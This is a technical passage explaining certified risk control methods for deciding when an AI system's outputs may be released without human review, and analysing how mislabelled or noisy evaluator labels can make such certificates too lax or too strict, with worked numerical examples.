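# How well the declared loss in certified risk control tracks intended harm when labels and evaluators disagree

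## What a risk certificate guarantees, and for which loss

Certified risk control is a family of statistical methods for deciding when a machine-learning system may act on a model's output without a person checking it. The model scores each output, and the system releases the output if its score passes a threshold. Otherwise, the system withholds it or sends it to a person. The methods use labelled examples to set the threshold so that the average of a stated loss stays below a limit, and the proof does not depend on how the model works. Researchers have applied them to tumour segmentation, image classification, medical summaries and the answers of language models.

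A risk certificate guarantees that the expected declared loss is at most a target, either with a stated probability over the labelled examples or on average over them. The declared loss is a number between 0 and 1 that a person or a program has assigned to an output. The operator usually worries instead about the intended harm, such as a patient taking the wrong dose or a customer relying on a clause that the contract doesn't contain. A bound on the declared loss is nearly a bound on this harm if the labels track it closely. Otherwise, the guarantee still holds for the declared loss but doesn't limit the harm.

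### Setting a threshold from labelled data

In all of these methods, developers train the model on one part of the data, freeze it, and keep back another part, the calibration set, for an evaluator to label. The evaluator may be an annotator, a panel, a string match or a language model acting as an automated judge. The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new case is equally likely. This assumption fails if, say, the new cases come from a different hospital.

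The oldest version, split conformal prediction, returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. A score measures how badly each candidate fits the input, and the set keeps every candidate whose score is at most

$$\hat\lambda = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest of the } n \text{ calibration scores.}$$

Here the calibration scores are those of the labelled answers, and α is the target risk, the upper limit on the certified risk. With 200 calibration examples and α = 10%, the cutoff is the 181st smallest score, and the labelled answer to a new case falls outside the set at most 10% of the time.

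Missing the right answer is only one kind of loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the idea to any bounded loss that never grows as the system becomes more cautious. Write $L_i(\lambda)$ for the loss on example $i$ at threshold λ, with larger λ meaning more caution, and $B$ for the largest loss possible (1 throughout this subject). Conformal risk control picks

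$$\hat\lambda=\inf\Big\{\lambda:\ \frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha\Big\},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \mathbb E\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big]\le\alpha .$$

The added $B$ stands in for the unseen case at its worst. Under exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so an average of at most α over all of them is an expected loss of at most α on the new one. With 200 examples and a 10% target the calibration losses may add up to 19.1, so 19 errors pass and 20 don't. (Nineteen scores lie above the 181st, which is the same rule seen from the other side.)

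That expectation averages over calibration sets as well as new cases, so an operator, who has only one calibration set, can end up with a risk above the target. In an experiment on detecting gut polyps in images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% target for the share of polyp pixels missed and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits. The mean was 9.87% and the standard deviation was 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

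Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, had already offered a guarantee for the single calibration set. Their method replaces the average calibration loss with an upper confidence bound $\hat R^{+}(\lambda)$ on the true risk $R(\lambda)$:

$$\hat\lambda=\inf\{\lambda:\hat R^{+}(\lambda')<\alpha\ \text{ for all }\lambda'\ge\lambda\},\qquad \mathbb P\big(R(\hat\lambda)\le\alpha\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

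With δ at 10%, a representative value, at most one calibration set in ten yields a threshold whose true risk exceeds the target.

Both methods need the loss to fall, or at least not rise, as caution increases. Without that condition conformal risk control can fail about as badly as anything can: its inventors built a loss for which the expected value comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, drop the condition by turning each of $N$ candidate thresholds into a hypothesis, "the risk at this threshold exceeds α". They compute a p-value $p_j$ for each and keep the thresholds with

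$$p_j\le \delta/N .$$

The division by $N$ corrects for testing many candidates. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) considers the case where every candidate is unsafe and the tests are independent. Without the correction, the chance of passing at least one is $1-(1-\delta)^N$, which is 88% with 20 candidates and δ at 10%. An alternative that doesn't require dividing by $N$ is to test the candidates in an order fixed beforehand, usually from cautious to bold, and stop at the first failure.

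The choice between methods depends on how many values must be set. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses conformal risk control for hallucinations, which require a single threshold, and Learn then Test for omissions, which require a pair of values chosen from a two-dimensional grid.

### Risk among the accepted outputs

An operator who releases some outputs and withholds others mostly wants to know about the released ones, the accepted outputs. Let $A$ be 1 if the system accepts an output and 0 otherwise. The selective risk, which Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, set out to control for deep networks, is

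$$R_{\text{sel}}=\frac{\mathbb E[A\,L]}{\mathbb E[A]} .$$

A risk guarantee can cover the average loss over all inputs or only over accepted outputs, and the two can differ widely. If a system accepts a fifth of its outputs, and half of those have a loss of 1 while all other losses are 0, its expected loss over all inputs is 10% and its selective risk is 50%. Yu and Liu (2026) point out in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* that standard conformal risk control bounds the expected loss over all inputs. They also want a certificate to guarantee a minimum acceptance rate, because a system that answers almost nothing can trivially meet a risk target.

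Selective risk also violates the monotonicity condition. Suppose a system accepts ten outputs and one is wrong. Raising the threshold slightly may remove a correct output, leaving one error in nine, so a stricter threshold can increase the risk. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) proves a guarantee for this case that gets looser the more the chosen threshold changes when a single example is removed from the data. He expects these changes to be small if scores rank outputs sensibly.

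For losses that are only ever 0 or 1, there is a more direct route with a guarantee for the single calibration set. Bates and colleagues say that the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, "should always be used" there. Suppose that $k$ calibration outputs pass the threshold and the evaluator labels $x$ of them harmful. The bound is the value $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom{k}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{k-j}=\delta .$$

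The left side is the probability of seeing $x$ or fewer harmful labels if the true rate were $b$. At any higher rate, this probability would be below δ, so rates above $b$ are implausible, and the threshold passes if $b\le\alpha$. With no harmful labels, the equation simplifies to $b=1-\delta^{1/k}$.

Searching over many thresholds needs the same correction as before. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, calculate its effect with 200 calibration points, each a candidate threshold, and δ at 10%. Each test then runs at a level of 0.0005, and 73 error-free accepted outputs are enough to certify a 10% target. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder bound that covers every loss between 0 and 1, needs 380, so it cannot certify even a perfect detector with those 200 points.

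With thousands of labels, the binomial bound is only slightly conservative. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, to pick a threshold for a 1% error target with δ at 0.1%, and the certified bound was 0.99%. On about 5,000 other images, the classifier answered for 79% and was wrong in 0.92% of its answers.

### What certificates do prevent

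It would be easy, in a discussion of what certificates leave out, to undersell them. The common alternative is to tune the threshold until the error rate on the calibration data dips below the limit, and then to call the system risk-controlled. Zhou and Wang audited this habit. In simulations with 200 calibration points and a 5% limit, the tuned threshold exceeded the limit on fresh data in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. On real scores, from detectors of faulty machine sounds and of AI-generated images, it overran in up to 68% of random splits. The cause is plain selection: the loosest threshold that passes has often passed by luck. (Where the limit sat well above the overall error rate, at 20% against 10%, the habit did no damage, since almost any threshold was safe.)

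On the same data, the certified rules exceeded the risk limit in 0 to 2% of the random splits, against a permitted 10%. As a check, Zhou and Wang pooled their simulations and found that none of the 2,700 certified runs exceeded its limit. A certificate therefore gives considerable protection, but it can sharply reduce how many inputs a rule accepts. At the 5% limit, the binomial rule accepted under 1% of inputs at best, and with weak detectors it accepted almost nothing at limits up to 20%.

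Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found a milder version of the same problem in language models that extract names, fill in structured fields or answer questions. Rules of thumb for withholding outputs missed their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. Kotte also shows that when the average loss over all outputs, μ, exceeds the target α, any valid method must withhold at least $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of them. For example, a 72-billion-parameter model with an average loss of 24% on a name-extraction task must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to reach a 10% target, however good its scores are.

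Exchangeability is the guarantee's weakest assumption. When Zhou and Wang calibrated on some groups of simulated data and tested on others, the certified rules exceeded their risk limit in 9% to 30% of trials. In the machine-sound data, nearly all the violations came from valves, a machine type the detector handled badly. But the audit still measured violations only for the declared loss. Its labels were about as reliable as labels can be, because a researcher who assembles real and generated photographs knows which are which, and few operators of language models have labels that reliable.

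### From the harm to the label

None of these guarantees covers whether the labels are correct. Every formula above assumes that the loss is already known. *Conformal Risk Control* is four years old, and its successors still make this assumption. For example, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) starts from "a known loss". In *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) acknowledge that the validity of their certificate is "relative to the declared loss".

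In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) borrow a four-level scheme from the social sciences: a broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, an instrument that measures it, and the individual measurements. They argue that machine-learning practitioners tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. For a risk certificate, the levels correspond roughly to the intended harm, the property chosen to represent it, the annotation rule (the written procedure that turns an output into a label, including who judges and how votes combine), and the evaluator's label.

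Suppose an assistant answers questions about medication from a hospital's documents. The intended harm is that a patient takes a wrong dose. Nobody can observe that while labelling a calibration set, so the operator instead counts a loss when the answer contains a claim that the documents don't support. This loss misses some harm, because an answer fully supported by an out-of-date document can give the wrong dose. It also counts harmless claims, such as an unsupported remark about the pharmacy's opening hours. Weighting errors by severity raises the same difficulty. In an illustration by Bates and colleagues, the loss is 100 for failing to list "stroke" among the possible diagnoses on a brain scan and 0.1 for failing to list "normal". Those weights are judgements about consequences, which calibration data can't verify.

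Next, the operator has to write down the scoring rule. If one of an answer's ten claims lacks support, the loss could be 1, because the answer contains an unsupported claim, or 0.1, because a tenth of its claims are unsupported. This choice changes the declared loss tenfold without changing the answer or its effect on the patient. With a panel of raters, the operator also has to choose how to combine their ratings. Under a majority vote of five, a case in which two raters see harm gets a loss of 0, the same as a case in which none do.

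Last, the evaluator makes mistakes in applying the rule. For question answering, Kotte's declared loss is 1 unless the answer matches the reference exactly, so a correct answer in unexpected wording can count as an error. A hurried annotator or a weak automated judge can instead accept a fluent but wrong answer. A second, more careful reading under the same rule can catch errors of this last kind, but not the earlier ones, which remain even if every rater follows the rule exactly.

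### The gap for binary losses

Where harm and label are both yes-or-no, the distance between them is a matter of bookkeeping. Let $H=1$ if an output is harmful and $L=1$ if the evaluator labels it harmful. For every single output,

$$H = L + H(1-L) - (1-H)L ,$$

as a check of the four possible combinations confirms. Averaging over the accepted outputs gives

$$\underbrace{P(H=1\mid A=1)}_{\text{harm}}=\underbrace{P(L=1\mid A=1)}_{\text{declared risk}}+\underbrace{P(H=1,L=0\mid A=1)}_{\text{missed harm}}-\underbrace{P(H=0,L=1\mid A=1)}_{\text{false alarms}} .$$

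This holds for any evaluator and any data. A certificate bounds the first term on the right and is silent about the other two.

Suppose a system has accepted 1,000 outputs, of which 119 are harmful. The evaluator flags 71 of those, and 9 harmless ones besides.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 71 | 48 | 119 |
| Harmless | 9 | 872 | 881 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

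The declared risk is 8.0%. Adding the missed harm (4.8%) and subtracting the false alarms (0.9%) gives a harm rate of 11.9%, which exceeds the 10% target that the declared risk appears to meet.

The calculation does not reveal the gap between declared loss and harm. If these are calibration outputs at one threshold fixed in advance, and δ is 5%, the binomial bound on the declared risk is about 9.6%, so the certificate is legitimate. The same calculation on the 119 harmful outputs would give about 13.7% and no certificate. More labels from the same evaluator would make the system look safer without closing this gap. With 100,000 outputs in the same proportions, the bound would tighten to about 8.1%, approaching the declared risk rather than the rate of harm.

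This evaluator looks acceptable on the usual measure, agreement, because it labels 943 of the 1,000 outputs correctly. But it labels 48 of the 119 harmful outputs harmless, a miss rate of 40%. Agreement hides this because most outputs are harmless. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs it labels harmful, is 1%. An operator who checked only the outputs labeled harmless would find harm in 48 of 920, a hidden-harm share of 5.2%.

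The declared risk can also exceed the true risk. If the same evaluator flags 60 of the 881 harmless outputs (just under 7%) instead of 9, the declared risk rises to 13.1%, above the true 11.9%, although the evaluator still misses 40% of the harmful outputs. At 48 false alarms, the declared and true risks are equal, even though 96 labels are wrong. A small false-alarm rate has a large effect because it applies to all 881 harmless outputs, while the miss rate applies to only 119 harmful ones.

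All of these rates refer to accepted outputs, and an evaluator may perform differently on these than on the full set of outputs. If the acceptance score already screens out obvious errors, the remaining harm may be the kind that evaluators miss. Any correction for evaluator error has to use the two error rates among accepted outputs.

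## Theorems on noisy labels: when a certificate errs on the safe side

Three numbers decide whether a certificate is too lax or too strict. All three refer to accepted outputs: the share $h$ that are harmful, the evaluator's miss rate $m$, and its false-alarm rate $f$. The evaluator flags a share $1-m$ of the harmful outputs and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, so the declared risk is

$$d=(1-m)\,h+f\,(1-h),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d-h=f(1-h)-m\,h .$$

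The certificate is too lax when missed harm, $mh$, exceeds false alarms, $f(1-h)$, and too strict when it is the other way round. The two cancel at a harm rate of

$$h^{*}=\frac{f}{m+f}.$$

The evaluator in the earlier example has a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so its declared risk matches the true rate of harm when 2.4% of accepted outputs are harmful. In that example 11.9% were harmful, so the declared risk was too low. If only 1% were harmful, the same evaluator's labels would give a declared risk of 1.6%, which is too high. Whether the declared risk is too high or too low therefore depends on the share of accepted outputs that are harmful as well as on the evaluator.

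The formula also shows what a certificate is worth when both error rates are known. If $m+f$ is below 1, a declared risk of at most α means that

$$h\le\frac{\alpha-f}{1-m-f}.$$

For this evaluator and a 10% target, the harm rate can be as high as 15.3%. Even a system that causes no harm has a declared risk of $f$, the false-alarm rate, so no system can meet a target below $f$.

Symmetric errors are the friendliest case. If the evaluator flips every label with the same probability $e$, then $m=f=e$ and

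$$d=h+e\,(1-2h).$$

The added term is positive whenever less than half of the accepted outputs are harmful. If 5% of labels are flipped at random, a true harm rate of 3.3% appears as 8%. Among 10,000 accepted outputs, about 333 are harmful, and the flips hide 17 of them while making 483 harmless outputs look harmful. To get under a 10% target, the system needs a true rate below 5.6%. Researchers who flip calibration labels at random, as some have done with language models, are therefore testing a case in which the certificate should be too strict.

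### Random errors and prediction sets

Much of the theory concerns split conformal prediction, where the intended harm is that the set of candidate answers lacks the true label, and the declared loss is 1 if the set lacks the annotator's label. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) concluded that correcting for wrong labels is unnecessary "except for pathological data distributions or noise sources". They have since narrowed the claim. Feldman, Einbinder and colleagues (2023) titled a summary of the work *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise*. The full journal version, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024), extends the analysis from prediction sets to general losses.

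Let $s$ be the score of the true label and $\tilde s$ the score of the annotator's label, with high scores meaning a bad fit. The central theorem is

$$\text{if } \mathbb P(\tilde s\le t)\le\mathbb P(s\le t)\ \text{ for all } t,\quad\text{then}\quad \mathbb P(Y\in \hat C_{\text{noisy}})\ge 1-\alpha .$$

In the terms used above, the declared risk must be at least the true risk at every possible cutoff. Calibration picks a cutoff that admits the annotator's label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Under this condition, the same cutoff admits the true label at least as often, so the guarantee also holds for the true label. If the two probabilities never differ by more than $u$, coverage is at most $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}+u$, which limits the excess caution.

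An operator can't check this condition directly, because it involves the scores of the true labels, which nobody has. Einbinder and colleagues therefore looked for kinds of noise that imply it. They use the general term "dispersive noise" for noise that spreads out the distribution of the label for a given input, for instance by raising its variance.

For classification into $K$ classes, coverage of the true label is at least $1-\alpha$ if the noise and the prediction set meet certain conditions. For each input, the noise must move every class's probability towards $1/K$ and keep the classes in the same order of likelihood. The prediction set must contain the most likely labels. Random flipping, which with probability $\varepsilon$ replaces the true label with one drawn uniformly from all $K$ classes, satisfies the conditions on the noise. Coverage in that case is at most $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}+\varepsilon\frac{K-1}{K}$.

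The condition on the set is restrictive. If every input has exactly one correct label, noise that preserves the order of the labels keeps that label the most likely. Any non-empty set of most likely labels then contains it, so coverage is 100% even without calibration. The result is therefore informative only where the input leaves the true label uncertain. The condition also rules out ranking errors, which real classifiers sometimes make.

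For random flips that don't depend on the input, a simpler calculation gets by without it. A randomly drawn label lands in the set in proportion to the set's size $|C|$, so

$$\mathbb P(\tilde Y\in C)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb P(Y\in C)+\varepsilon\,\frac{\mathbb E|C|}{K}.$$

The set therefore covers the true label more often than the noisy one whenever it does better than a random set of the same size. Almost any trained model meets this condition, which is probably why the experiments came out so well even with ordinary neural networks.

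One of those experiments used CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small pictures, each labelled by about 50 people. Einbinder and colleagues calibrated on one annotator's labels for 2,000 of the pictures and took the majority vote as the truth on the other 8,000. The single annotator disagreed with the majority on about 5% of pictures. With a 90% target, calibrating on clean labels gave 90% coverage, while calibrating on the single annotator's labels gave about 93% coverage and larger prediction sets. In a ten-class simulation with 5% of labels flipped at random, coverage rose to around 94%.

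### Numerical labels and other losses

When the label is a number, such as a house price, the system returns an interval. Einbinder and colleagues prove that coverage stays at or above the target if the error added to the label is symmetric around zero, the true values for a given input have a symmetric distribution with one peak, and the interval contains their median. The size of the errors may vary with the input. They tested the result on photographs that about 200 people had rated for beauty. They calibrated on the average of ten randomly chosen ratings and treated the average of all the ratings as the truth. The intervals were wider than necessary and covered the truth more than 90% of the time.

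However, the guarantee can fail even when noise spreads the labels out. In one simulation, where the true values cluster at two sharp peaks and an interval can leave one out, ordinary bell-shaped noise broke the guarantee.

For a general loss $L(y)$ of a numerical label $y$, with the interval held fixed, they use the curvature of the loss. If the second derivative lies between $q$ and $Q$, and the error $Z$ in the label is independent with mean zero, then

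$$\mathbb E[L(\tilde Y)]-\tfrac12 Q\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)\ \le\ \mathbb E[L(Y)]\ \le\ \mathbb E[L(\tilde Y)]-\tfrac12 q\,\mathrm{Var}(Z).$$

If the loss is convex, $q$ can't be negative, so the true risk is at most the declared risk. With squared error, for example, label noise adds its variance to the measured loss. This doesn't apply to a yes-or-no harm label, because errors can only raise the label of a harmless output and lower that of a harmful one, so they can't average zero in either group.

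The false negative proportion is the share of true labels that the system leaves out of its prediction set. It is closer to the losses operators care about. Einbinder and colleagues give two sets of conditions under which calibration on noisy labels still controls it. Both require the prediction set to contain the most likely labels.

For images with several labels each, every label must flip with probability below one half, the image must fully determine the true labels, and the number of noisy labels for a given image must be constant. The flips may depend on one another and on the image. For segmentation, where the labels are pixels, the image needn't determine the truth. Instead, pixels must be independent of one another given the image, and flips must be equally likely for every pixel in an image and independent of the truth and of each other. (Neighbouring pixels of a polyp are plainly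 not independent, and an appendix has a version that relaxes this.)

The segmentation result is unsurprising given equal flip rates. Most pixels in a medical image show healthy tissue, so the flips add many more false polyp labels than they remove true ones. Most of these false labels fall outside the region that the system marks, so they count as misses.

In experiments, the true risk met its target under conditions the theorems don't cover. On polyp images with a 10% flip rate, it stayed below target even when the flips hit whole rectangles at once. Another test joined pictures from a crowd-labelled collection into grids of four, with 40% of the labels wrong for detailed categories and 25% for broader ones. The true risk was within the target at every level tried, although the number of noisy labels varied from one labelling to another, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

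In a smaller test, nine people who were asked to spend under 30 seconds per image labeled everyday photographs. On average, they left out 1.25 labels per image and wrongly added 0.5. That pattern could have made the labels too lenient, but the true risk again stayed within the target. The result is encouraging, though the calibration set had only 105 images.

### Errors that make a certificate too lax

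Noise can also lower coverage. Einbinder and colleagues changed which 5% of the labels were wrong in the ten-class simulation. Coverage of the true label, against a target of 90%, was roughly as follows:

| Which labels are wrong | Coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Random ones | 94% |
| Those in the pairs of classes most often confused | 89% |
| Those the model got wrong, changed to the answer it thought likeliest | 85% or 87%, depending on the score |
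| Those that lower the cutoff most | 85% |

The last row shows the worst case. Each wrong label can hide at most one failure, so if 5% of labels are wrong, coverage can fall from 90% to 85% but no lower.

They also tried moving labels from the rarest class to the most frequent one, and coverage again fell below the target. They describe this kind of mislabeling as "not uncommon in medical applications", since an annotator who sees few abnormal scans may mark one as normal. It is also the kind to worry about with harm labels, because harmful outputs are rare. An evaluator that overlooks some of them without raising false alarms has $m>0$ and $f=0$, so by the apparent-risk formula, its labels always make the declared risk too low.

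Einbinder and colleagues consider it unlikely that label noise would mark the model's mistakes as correct, except in a malicious attack. That may hold when people label photographs, but it is less reassuring for an automated judge. A language model prone to accepting the same wrong answers as the model it evaluates would produce this error without any attack.

Coverage can also fall short when labels are numerical. In simulations, it fell below 90% when the noise pulled every value part of the way towards the mean, because the labels looked more predictable than the true values. It also fell when the noise pushed all values upwards, but only if the model had trained on the shifted labels too.

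A general impossibility result underlies these cases. For any noise that changes how often the labels occur, some score function makes calibration on noisy labels cover the truth less often than calibration on clean ones. The construction gives a low score to labels that the noise makes more common and a high score to all others, so calibration scores tend to be lower on noisy labels than on clean ones. Nobody would deliberately choose such a score function, but because one exists, assumptions about the noise alone cannot guarantee safety.

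The same holds for class-dependent noise, in which each true class has its own probabilities of turning into each of the others. This noise is safe for every mix of classes only if wrong labels, on balance, fit the model's predictions worse than the true ones do. Einbinder and colleagues concede that we cannot know which noise meets this condition without assumptions about the model and the score.

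An operator who can limit the amount of noise, though not its kind, can lower the target to compensate. Let ε bound the total variation distance between noisy and true labels, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. (The share of wrong labels is always at least this large, so it can serve as ε.) Running the procedure at

$$\alpha'=\alpha-\frac{2n}{n+1}\,\varepsilon$$

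keeps coverage of the true label at $1-\alpha$ or more for any score function. (The 2022 version prints a plus sign, evidently a slip, since a higher error level gives smaller sets.) With ε at 2%, a 10% target becomes about 6%. With ε at 5% almost nothing is left of it, and the system has to return nearly every label. Einbinder and colleagues themselves doubt that the correction is of much use, because the distance is hard to estimate without clean labels.

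### Corrections for a known kind of noise

When a certificate errs on the safe side, the system returns larger prediction sets or, if it accepts and withholds outputs, accepts fewer of them. Several methods try to correct for this excess caution by assuming a model of the noise.

Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise*, assume random flips at a known rate ε. Since the annotator's label $\tilde y$ may be wrong, they replace its score with an estimate of the true label's score:

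$$\hat S(x,\tilde y)=(1-\varepsilon)\,S(x,\tilde y)+\frac{\varepsilon}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}S(x,i).$$

The second term averages over all $k$ classes, as if each were equally likely to be the true one. The method calibrates a cutoff on these estimates and applies it to the ordinary scores of new cases. The table shows results on four medical image datasets with 20% noise and a 90% target. Each cell gives the average number of labels in the set and the coverage of the true label.

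| Images | Clean labels | Noise ignored | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cells, 8 classes | 3.47; 90.0% | 5.14; 97.6% | 3.87; 92.6% |
| Colon tissue, 9 classes | 4.27; 90.0% | 6.21; 96.1% | 5.16; 93.6% |
| Skin lesions, 7 classes | 3.95; 90.2% | 5.10; 95.4% | 4.37; 92.4% |
| Abdominal CT, 11 classes | 4.07; 90.0% | 6.67; 98.4% | 5.20; 95.2% |

The corrected sets are smaller everywhere, and coverage stays above the target, but Penso and Goldberger show this only by experiment. Their theoretical argument requires a classifier that ranks the classes correctly, and it covers a variant that also uses the altered score on new cases. That variant gave sets about as large as those obtained by ignoring the noise, and larger ones for kidney cells.

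*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a procedure that corrects the threshold instead of the score. It also assumes random flips at a rate that the operator knows or estimates during training. The mixture equation given earlier for random flips can be solved for the coverage of the true label:

$$\mathbb P(Y\in C_q)=\frac{\mathbb P(\tilde Y\in C_q)-\varepsilon\,\mathbb E|C_q|/K}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

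The right-hand side can be computed from the noisy labels and ε, so the operator can look for the smallest cutoff $q$ at which the estimate reaches $1-\alpha$. Ignoring random noise makes the sets too large, but an operator who assumes too much noise loses the guarantee. Suppose the labels are clean, the operator assumes 20% flips, and the sets contain 40% of the classes on average. The estimate then reaches 90% at a cutoff where the true coverage is only 80%.

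Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, allow errors to be one-sided. They treat each class separately and define a coverage inflation factor,

$$\Delta_k(t)=\mathbb P\big(\hat s(X,k)\le t\mid Y=k\big)-\mathbb P\big(\hat s(X,k)\le t\mid\tilde Y=k\big),$$

where $\hat s(X,k)$ is the score of label $k$. Among cases that truly belong to class $k$, ordinary calibration gives a coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ plus the expected value of this factor at the chosen cutoff. When scores have no ties, coverage exceeds that sum by at most one over the number of calibration examples labelled $k$, plus one. The factor can be positive or negative, and the result needs no assumption about how the labels went wrong.

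Estimating the factor requires an assumption about the label noise. Sesia and colleagues assume that, given the true label, the annotator's label doesn't depend on the input. Cases labelled $k$ are then a mixture of cases from each true class, in proportions $M_{kl}=\mathbb P(Y=l\mid\tilde Y=k)$.

With two classes, harmful and harmless, each labelled group is a mixture of the two true groups. In the earlier example, 5.2% of the outputs labelled harmless were harmful, and 11.3% of those labelled harmful were harmless. An operator who knows both proportions can calculate the scores in the true groups from the observed scores in the labelled groups. This fails only if the proportions add up to exactly 100%, because the labels then carry no information. The method then raises or lowers the cutoff to cancel the inflation.

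The resulting guarantee holds for a classifier of any accuracy. It includes a safety margin for estimation error. This margin shrinks with the square root of the number of examples in the smallest labelled class, which for harm labels is usually the flagged outputs. With 80 flagged outputs and the proportions above, the published formula gives a margin of about 12 percentage points for the harmful class, which is more than a 10% target.

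Sesia and colleagues note that the proportions are known in some applications, such as surveys that randomise answers to protect privacy. When they are unknown, an extension needs only a confidence region for the inverse of the mixture matrix, estimated on separate data, but this makes the method more conservative. On CIFAR-10H, their methods gave smaller prediction sets than ordinary calibration and kept coverage valid.

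### Errors that depend on the output

The two lines of work make nearly opposite assumptions. Einbinder and colleagues' conditions often let errors depend on the input but require them to spread the labels out. Sesia and colleagues allow errors in one direction but require the error rates to be the same for every input with the same true label. An evaluator that catches blatant harm but overlooks subtle harm satisfies neither set of assumptions.

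The assumption in Sesia and colleagues also matters for selective risk. The system accepts outputs based on the input and the model's answer, so if the miss rate is the same for all harmful outputs, it is the same for the accepted ones. An operator could then measure the evaluator's error rates on any batch of outputs. Otherwise, accepting some outputs and not others changes the rates.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 harmful outputs, most of them blatant. The evaluator misses 2.5% of the blatant ones and 60% of the subtle ones. The acceptance score works as intended and removes 90% of the blatant outputs, but only 10% of the subtle ones.

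| Harmful outputs | All | Missed by the evaluator | Accepted | Accepted and missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 800 | 20 | 80 | 2 |
| Subtle | 200 | 120 | 180 | 108 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 260 | 110 |

The evaluator misses 14% of all harmful outputs, but 42% of the harmful outputs that the system accepts. If the system also accepts 2,340 harmless outputs, and the evaluator flags 2% of them, the true harm rate among accepted outputs is 10% and the declared risk is 7.6%. Correcting the declared risk with the overall miss rate lowers it to 6.6%, which is further from the truth, because a 14% miss rate with 2% false alarms would make the declared risk too high at this level of harm.

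Estimating error rates from the noisy labels alone runs into the same difficulty. Such work usually estimates the transition matrix, which gives the probability that each true class receives each label. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) explains that existing estimators are fragile because they depend on estimating the probability of a noisy label at individual points, and one poor estimate can make the whole matrix inaccurate. They also lack finite-sample guarantees.

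The proposed method estimates each column of the matrix from a group of examples, selected to minimise the share of wrongly selected examples while keeping the group above a minimum size. A group should give a steadier estimate than a single point, but one selected for containing few mistakes will tend to consist of clear-cut cases. If the evaluator does better on those, the estimated miss rate will be too low for the subtle harm that gets past the acceptance score.

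When errors vary from case to case, it can help to record what might explain them. In *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels*, Feldman, Bates and Romano (2026) build on a method for noisy or missing labels that uses privileged information, meaning facts available for the labelled examples but not for new cases, such as who labelled each output and how long they took. Such records can help only as far as they account for the evaluator's mistakes. If tired and rested annotators overlook the same subtle errors, their working hours can't be used to estimate the miss rate, and someone has to recheck a sample of the accepted outputs to estimate it.

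## Experiments that flip calibration labels at random

Operators can't see the true label behind a noisy one, but researchers can start from labels they trust, corrupt a known share of those in the calibration set, choose the threshold as usual, and count errors against untouched test labels. Three 2026 studies did this for systems built on language models, flipping labels uniformly at random. In all three, the systems made fewer errors and gave far fewer answers.

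### Science questions with spoiled labels

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to give certificates that hold for separate groups of questions. A system with an average error rate below 10% can still get far more than 10% of the hard questions wrong, so the method sets a threshold for each group and makes each test stricter to allow for the number of groups.

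Their noise test used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. The target was 10% and δ was 5%. They split the questions in half at random 500 times, each time calibrating on one half with the exact binomial bound and testing on the other.

| Calibration labels flipped | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Splits with errors above 10% |
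|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

The label-flipping test seems to use the ordinary procedure, which sets a single threshold for all questions, rather than the paper's own group method. The test's results without flips are identical to those the paper reports for the single threshold, whereas the group method answered only 47.8% of questions on the same data.

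In the first row, 11% of splits exceeded the limit, though δ allows only 5%, and label noise was not the cause. Salem and colleagues attribute the excess to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, but the binomial bound is valid at any sample size. A more likely cause is that the procedure picks the loosest passing threshold out of 100 without correcting for the search. Another is that the test set is so small that the measured error rate can exceed 10% by chance when the true rate is below it. Flipping 1% of the labels nearly halved the overruns, so the noise partly masked a weakness in the procedure.

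### A certificate for automated judges

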